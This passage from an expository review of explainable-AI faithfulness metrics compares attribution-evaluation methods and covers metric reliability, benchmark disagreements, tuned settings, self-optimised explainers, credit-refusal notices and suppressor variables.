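Random attributions score about 0, and perfect ones score 1. By this measure, the attributions were better for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, but by DS they were better for class 0 in six. The Spearman correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the data set and class.

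This is good evidence that DS can misidentify which class has better-located attributions. It does not establish that DS mismeasures faithfulness, because a network may use only part of a pattern. Baer and colleagues suggest that this happened with level shifts, where the attributions seemed to focus on the points where the level changed. A network might also recognise the weaker pattern partly by the absence of a strong one, in which case there is no single location for the attributions to mark.

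The design of the removal test may also account for some of the disagreement. The test replaced as many points as the pattern contained, so in the data sets with patterns of different lengths it replaced 30 points for class 0 and 60 for class 1. Replacing the same number of points for both classes would show how much of the reversal remains.

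## Testing the metrics themselves and explaining their disagreements

Comparing two scores, as Baer and colleagues did, can reveal a conflict without showing which score is wrong. Researchers test a metric by checking whether its results are consistent, whether other metrics agree with it, and whether it gives high scores to explanations that are correct by construction.

### Consistency from image to image

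Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, adapted tests from psychology, where several raters may assess the same person. In their version the images act as the raters, and a reliable metric should rank the attribution methods in much the same order on every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's α, the measure of agreement that Walker and colleagues later used:

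α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Random rankings give an α of about 0, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and applied four attribution methods to all 10,000 test images. For AOPC, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image with either the average colour or random colours. For the faithfulness estimate, they replaced 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time.

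| Metric | α, average colour | α, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including an edge detector, which ignores the network, raised the highest value to 0.48, still well below 0.65. The value rose because AOPC ranked the edge detector low fairly consistently.

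The ranking on one image therefore poorly predicts the ranking on another, but an average over many images can be reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over N raters, here images, as Nα/(1 + (N − 1)α). With an α of 0.13, this gives 0.94 for 100 images. Such a metric would be unsuitable for judging the explanation for a single patient but could give a repeatable ranking in a benchmark.

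A repeatable ranking can also be wrong. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, the ranking of methods was the reverse of the one from removing the most relevant first, and the edge detector was among the best. They suggest that edge-like maps assign low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, where replacing pixels removes little information. Methods with negative attributions did worse than random orderings in this test, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 0.8. This is probably because removing evidence against a class can hardly raise a probability that is already above 0.99.

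They also correlated the two versions of AOPC across images, and for SHAP the correlation was 0.77. A high value is good in one version and bad in the other, so if they used the raw values, the two versions tend to disagree about which images have good attributions. The correlation would then mean that for some images the model's score drops easily in either removal order, and that both versions partly measure how fragile a prediction is.

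Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network cannot support general conclusions, and recommend that users repeat the checks on their own models. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of the tests, notes that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, a metric that always ranked attribution methods in the same arbitrary order would have an α of 1 without measuring faithfulness.

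### Agreement between metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest comparison of metrics. The benchmark covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. It uses images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three data sets and three networks for each.

For each attribution method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks on the 11 faithfulness metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, they were in 44% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for a method that covers parts of the image to 100% for Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many references. The test has little power with only 11 ranks, so failing it does not show that a method's ranks were random. The typical standard deviation of a method's ranks was about 3.4, compared with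 4.9 for random ranks from 1 to 17, which suggests that the metrics agreed weakly.

Some conflicts were extreme. One attention-based method ranked first on both region perturbation (Samek and colleagues' AOPC) and ROAD, but 16th of 17 on faithfulness correlation.

To limit the influence of outliers, Klein and colleagues take the median score for each combination of data set and network, average these medians, and rank the methods separately on each metric. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. Using ranks prevents one metric with huge values from dominating, but it also gives every metric equal weight. Several of the 11 metrics are variants of the removal curve, so any bias they share counts several times.

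In the published ranks for the three-dimensional scans, three correlation-based metrics rank all 17 methods in the same order, which closely follows the order in which the paper lists them. Tied or undefined scores, which the software then ordered by position, are a more likely cause than perfect agreement. The attention-based method has a good average rank of 6.2 on these data, but this worsens to 8.1 without those three metrics.

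Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point. Its average faithfulness rank was second on images and fourth on scans, but only joint eighth of 14 on point clouds, so the recommendation is weaker there. Klein and colleagues also found that rankings usually carried over between data sets and networks of the same kind, unlike in the August 2026 benchmark.

LATEC does not cover tabular data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) scored three attribution methods on 32 tabular data sets. They concluded that explanation quality did not always follow the model's accuracy and seemed to depend mainly on the data's complexity and the features' distributions. A low score on an unusual data set may therefore be due to the data as much as to the attribution method.

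### Models with known explanations

Agreement between metrics does not show which one is right, so Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested metrics on decision trees, which they could read directly. They trained the trees to predict a number based on the count of circles, squares and crosses in an artificial image. A tree reaches its prediction by testing one pixel after another. They took the pixels on that path as the correct explanation and weighted each by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at a step of the tree.

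One tree learned from images of shapes on a black background, and another from images of shapes on photographs of textures. The researchers argued that if the explanations are perfect, the metrics should give perfect scores on the 2,000 test images from each set.

| Metric | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
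| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

They concluded that current metrics are too unreliable for real use. The results do not support so broad a conclusion, because the explanations were not perfect in the sense these metrics measure. Impurity describes the training data, not how much changing a pixel would change the prediction for this image. A pixel on the path can have a large weight even if changing it leaves the prediction the same, because the other branch may end at the same value.

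The infidelity scores show that the attributions were in the wrong units. The formula for the labels keeps them between −0.92 and 0.92, and a tree's predictions stay within the range of its training labels, so a prediction can change by at most 1.84, or 3.4 when squared. Yet the largest infidelity score was about 48 billion, so the changes predicted from the attributions must have been far too large. The rescaled version of infidelity would have corrected this. The image with that score also contributed more than a quarter of the average of 86 million, so the median would have been more informative.

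The expectation that region perturbation should score 1 is also unfounded, because the highest possible AOPC varies between models and is unknown for these trees. Faithfulness correlation cannot always reach 1 either when a model has interactions.

The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is more informative. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute it to off-distribution inputs, since a black patch blends into a black background but not into a texture. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different trees. Testing one tree with several replacement values would show whether the replacement value matters on its own. AttributionLab avoids the problem with the weights because its researchers built the network by hand.

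### A proof that exact metrics can conflict

Some disagreements would remain even if every metric were computed without error. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In November 2026 they proved that this is true of any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

The proof adds infidelity to the earlier example of a four-feature model with a score of 20, in which comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict. Infidelity replaces one feature at a time with 0, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the two features with the highest attributions.

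| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | x₂, x₃ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | x₃, x₄ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on a different metric. The one in the top row matches the drop in score from removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is 0. But x₁ contributes little without x₃ and x₄. With only x₁ and x₂ present, the score is 1, which gives this attribution the worst sufficiency.

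The proof doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice, but they can occur even with a linear model, where infidelity and AOPC ranked the rival and doubled attributions in opposite orders.

### Unclear claims or poor measurement

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. A faithful explanation is supposed to be accurate about the model, but its accuracy can be judged only once its meaning is clear. A set of highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness tests the first meaning and sufficiency tests the second, so the two metrics can disagree and both be correct.

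They support this by rewriting eight metrics in terms of comparison, assessment and aggregation. All eight evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, but they differ in what they assume the explanation means. The metrics share this standard partly because the framework excludes those that retrain the model, such as ROAR.

The rival view is that many metrics measure badly. The findings of Tomsett and colleagues and of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues support this view, as does the work on ROAD. ROAD's better method of filling in removed pixels brought the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first rankings much closer together, which would not have happened if they had disagreed only because they test different claims.

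Metrics can therefore disagree either because they test different claims or because they measure the same claim with error. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the replacement value, may concern either the claim or its measurement. The distinction matters when metrics conflict, because averaging noisy measurements of the same claim reduces the error, but averaging metrics that test different claims can hide the result for the claim the user cares about. LATEC's average ranks have this weakness.

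### What a credit refusal must explain

A specific purpose can narrow the choice of metric. United States lenders must send notices to rejected applicants, and according to official guidance, the reasons stated in them must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

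Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default between the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Ranking notices this way is equivalent to using a weighted version of faithfulness correlation.

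The choice of reference profile depends partly on the purpose of the notice. Applicants want to know why they fell short of approval, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile close to the approval threshold. One method in the official guidance likewise uses the averages for applicants at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published example uses a much stronger one.

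This can change the reasons. Suppose a model adds 2 to the risk score for each missed payment and subtracts 1 for each year of credit history. The applicant has two missed payments and five years of history. Compared with someone who has no missed payments and ten years of history, the applicant's short history contributes 5 and the missed payments 4, so history is the top reason. Compared with a barely approved applicant, who might have no missed payments and four years of history, the missed payments still contribute 4, but the extra year of history lowers the score by 1.

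The purpose does not settle how to treat interactions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4. If the lender had recorded credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

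Testing each factor alone would fix this case but fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. A lender could report both the Shapley ranking and the effect of correcting each factor. Many research benchmarks have no such purpose to guide these choices, so their designers have more freedom.

### Settings chosen to favour a method

Wickstrøm and colleagues showed how a researcher could exploit that freedom. They listed 18 combinations of settings that are common in published work, with three step sizes, three kinds of replacement, and normalisation on or off. They then searched for the combination that most favoured a chosen attribution method over its competitors. These are the areas under the removal curve for 500 chest X-rays, where lower is better:

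| Method | Usual settings | Tuned for LRP | Tuned for the gradient | Tuned for Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 21.31 | 43.53 | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Gradient | 23.28 | 47.42 | 19.61 | 19.95 |
| Kernel SHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | 19.55 |

Each method comes first when the settings are tuned for it, though some of the leads are small and this did not hold on every data set. On ImageNet, the gradient method stayed ahead throughout, although tuning for Kernel SHAP reduced the gradient method's lead over it from 3.79 to 0.45. A researcher can produce the same effect without intending to deceive anyone, by trying several reasonable settings and reporting the one that gives the clearest result.

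As a defence, they propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages a method's rank over every setting a in an agreed set A:

Mean Resilience Rank = (1/|A|) × Σₐ (rank under a) / M

M is the number of methods compared. Ranks start at 0 for the lowest score, so lower values are better. Over all four data sets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The gradient was best under the usual settings on three of the four data sets, but by this measure it came last on all four. The standard deviations, between 0.14 and 0.31, are too large for a firm conclusion about LRP and Kernel SHAP.

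The defence needs many more model runs, and someone still has to choose the settings. If one method does well with blurring, adding several strengths of blur would improve its average rank. Publishing the list of settings before seeing any results, and then reporting the results for every setting, would make it harder to favour a method this way.

### Explainers trained on the metrics that judge them

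A method can also be designed to score well. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) keeps the explained model fixed and trains a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce attribution maps with the best insertion and deletion areas. During training, Ra-NEM ranks the features of an image, the procedure keeps a random number of the top features, and the loss falls as the explained model's probability for its original class rises. The procedure adds random noise to the ranking and uses a smooth approximation of the selection step so that Ra-NEM can be trained by gradient descent.

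On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 on insertion area minus deletion area, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16. These scores show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence that the maps are more faithful, because *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* trains and tests Ra-NEM on the same quantity.

Tests outside the training objective are more useful. Removing pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed ResNet50's predicted class after an average of 16.8% of the image was removed, compared with 24.2% for RISE. But like the training objective, this test follows a removal order, and it fills pixels with zeros, one of the three replacements used in training. The paper's check on different replacements uses the same three, so it does not show how Ra-NEM would perform with a new one.

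An explainer trained this way may learn the model's reactions to damaged inputs. In the earlier example where setting x₄ to 0 triggered a false drop, a network trained on AOPC would learn to rank x₄ first. Image masks create a similar risk because their shapes can act as false evidence. Ra-NEM's maps follow object outlines closely, which could mean that they locate the evidence well or that the outlines themselves help the classifier.

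Guo and colleagues go further with DeepFaith, which uses ten faithfulness metrics to train an explainer. They collect explanations from existing methods and discard any that fall below a threshold on any of the ten. The explainer first learns to imitate the remaining explanations. It then learns to make the summed attributions for a set of features follow the change in the model's score when that set is removed. DeepFaith had the best or joint-best average rank on all 12 tasks, but it was evaluated with the same ten metrics used to filter its training examples.

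Their theorem is that one attribution can be optimal on all ten metrics, assuming that some attribution gives the best possible correlation for every collection of feature sets. No attribution can do this for Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model. Removing x₂ alone lowers the score by 3 and removing x₄ alone lowers it by 1, so x₂ needs a larger attribution than x₄. But removing x₃ and x₄ together lowers it by 19, while removing x₂ and x₃ together lowers it by 15, so x₄ needs a larger attribution than x₂.

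Outliers pose a further risk for both explainers. Each predicts an attribution map from patterns learned in training, so an unusual input may be unfamiliar to the explainer as well as to the model. Both studies tested on held-out examples from the same data sets. A fair test of these methods needs planted ground truth, replacement values not used in training, and a separate set of unusual inputs.

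### Useful features that carry no information about the outcome

Even a perfect faithfulness metric would not answer the objection raised by suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes these as variables that improve a model's predictions although they carry no information about the outcome by themselves. The noise-only features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data were suppressor variables. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading.

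Their simplest example has an outcome y, an unrelated feature x₂, and a measurement x₁ = y − x₂. The model s(x) = x₁ + x₂ recovers y exactly. Let y be 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let x₂ be −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability in both groups. A sick patient with x₂ = 2 has x₁ = −1 and a score of 1. With a replacement value of 0, the correct attribution is (−1, 2), so x₂ gets the larger value even though it is unrelated to the disease.

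This attribution does well on faithfulness metrics. Replacing x₂ lowers the score by 2 and replacing x₁ raises it by 1, exactly as the attribution predicts, and its infidelity is 0. But a doctor could wrongly infer that x₂ is a risk factor, or reject a sound model for relying on it.

Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should assign importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. They list the gradient, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that fail this requirement. In their view, people cannot reliably use such methods for purposes such as checking models, discovering new relationships and finding ways to change an outcome.

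The natural reply is that faithfulness concerns only what the model does, and this model needs x₂. With x₁ alone, the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 67%, because the readings 1 and −1 are equally common among sick and healthy patients. An explanation that gave x₂ no credit would be wrong about the model, and a developer who trusted it might delete a necessary input.

This is a good defence of the metrics, but not of users who treat a faithful explanation as evidence about the disease. Haufe and colleagues add that even saying that the model "uses" x₂ needs care. If x₂ changed in a real patient, x₁ would change by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the score would stay the same. A removal test changes x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, so it predicts what happens to the score if a clerk records x₂ wrongly, but not if the patient's x₂ changes.

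Reporting each feature's association with the outcome beside its attribution would warn users about suppressors. But it can't replace the attribution, because features that matter only in combination may also have no association of their own. If patients are sick exactly when two yes-or-no test results differ, and all four combinations are equally common, neither result alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. Haufe and colleagues' requirement would rule out assigning importance to either result.
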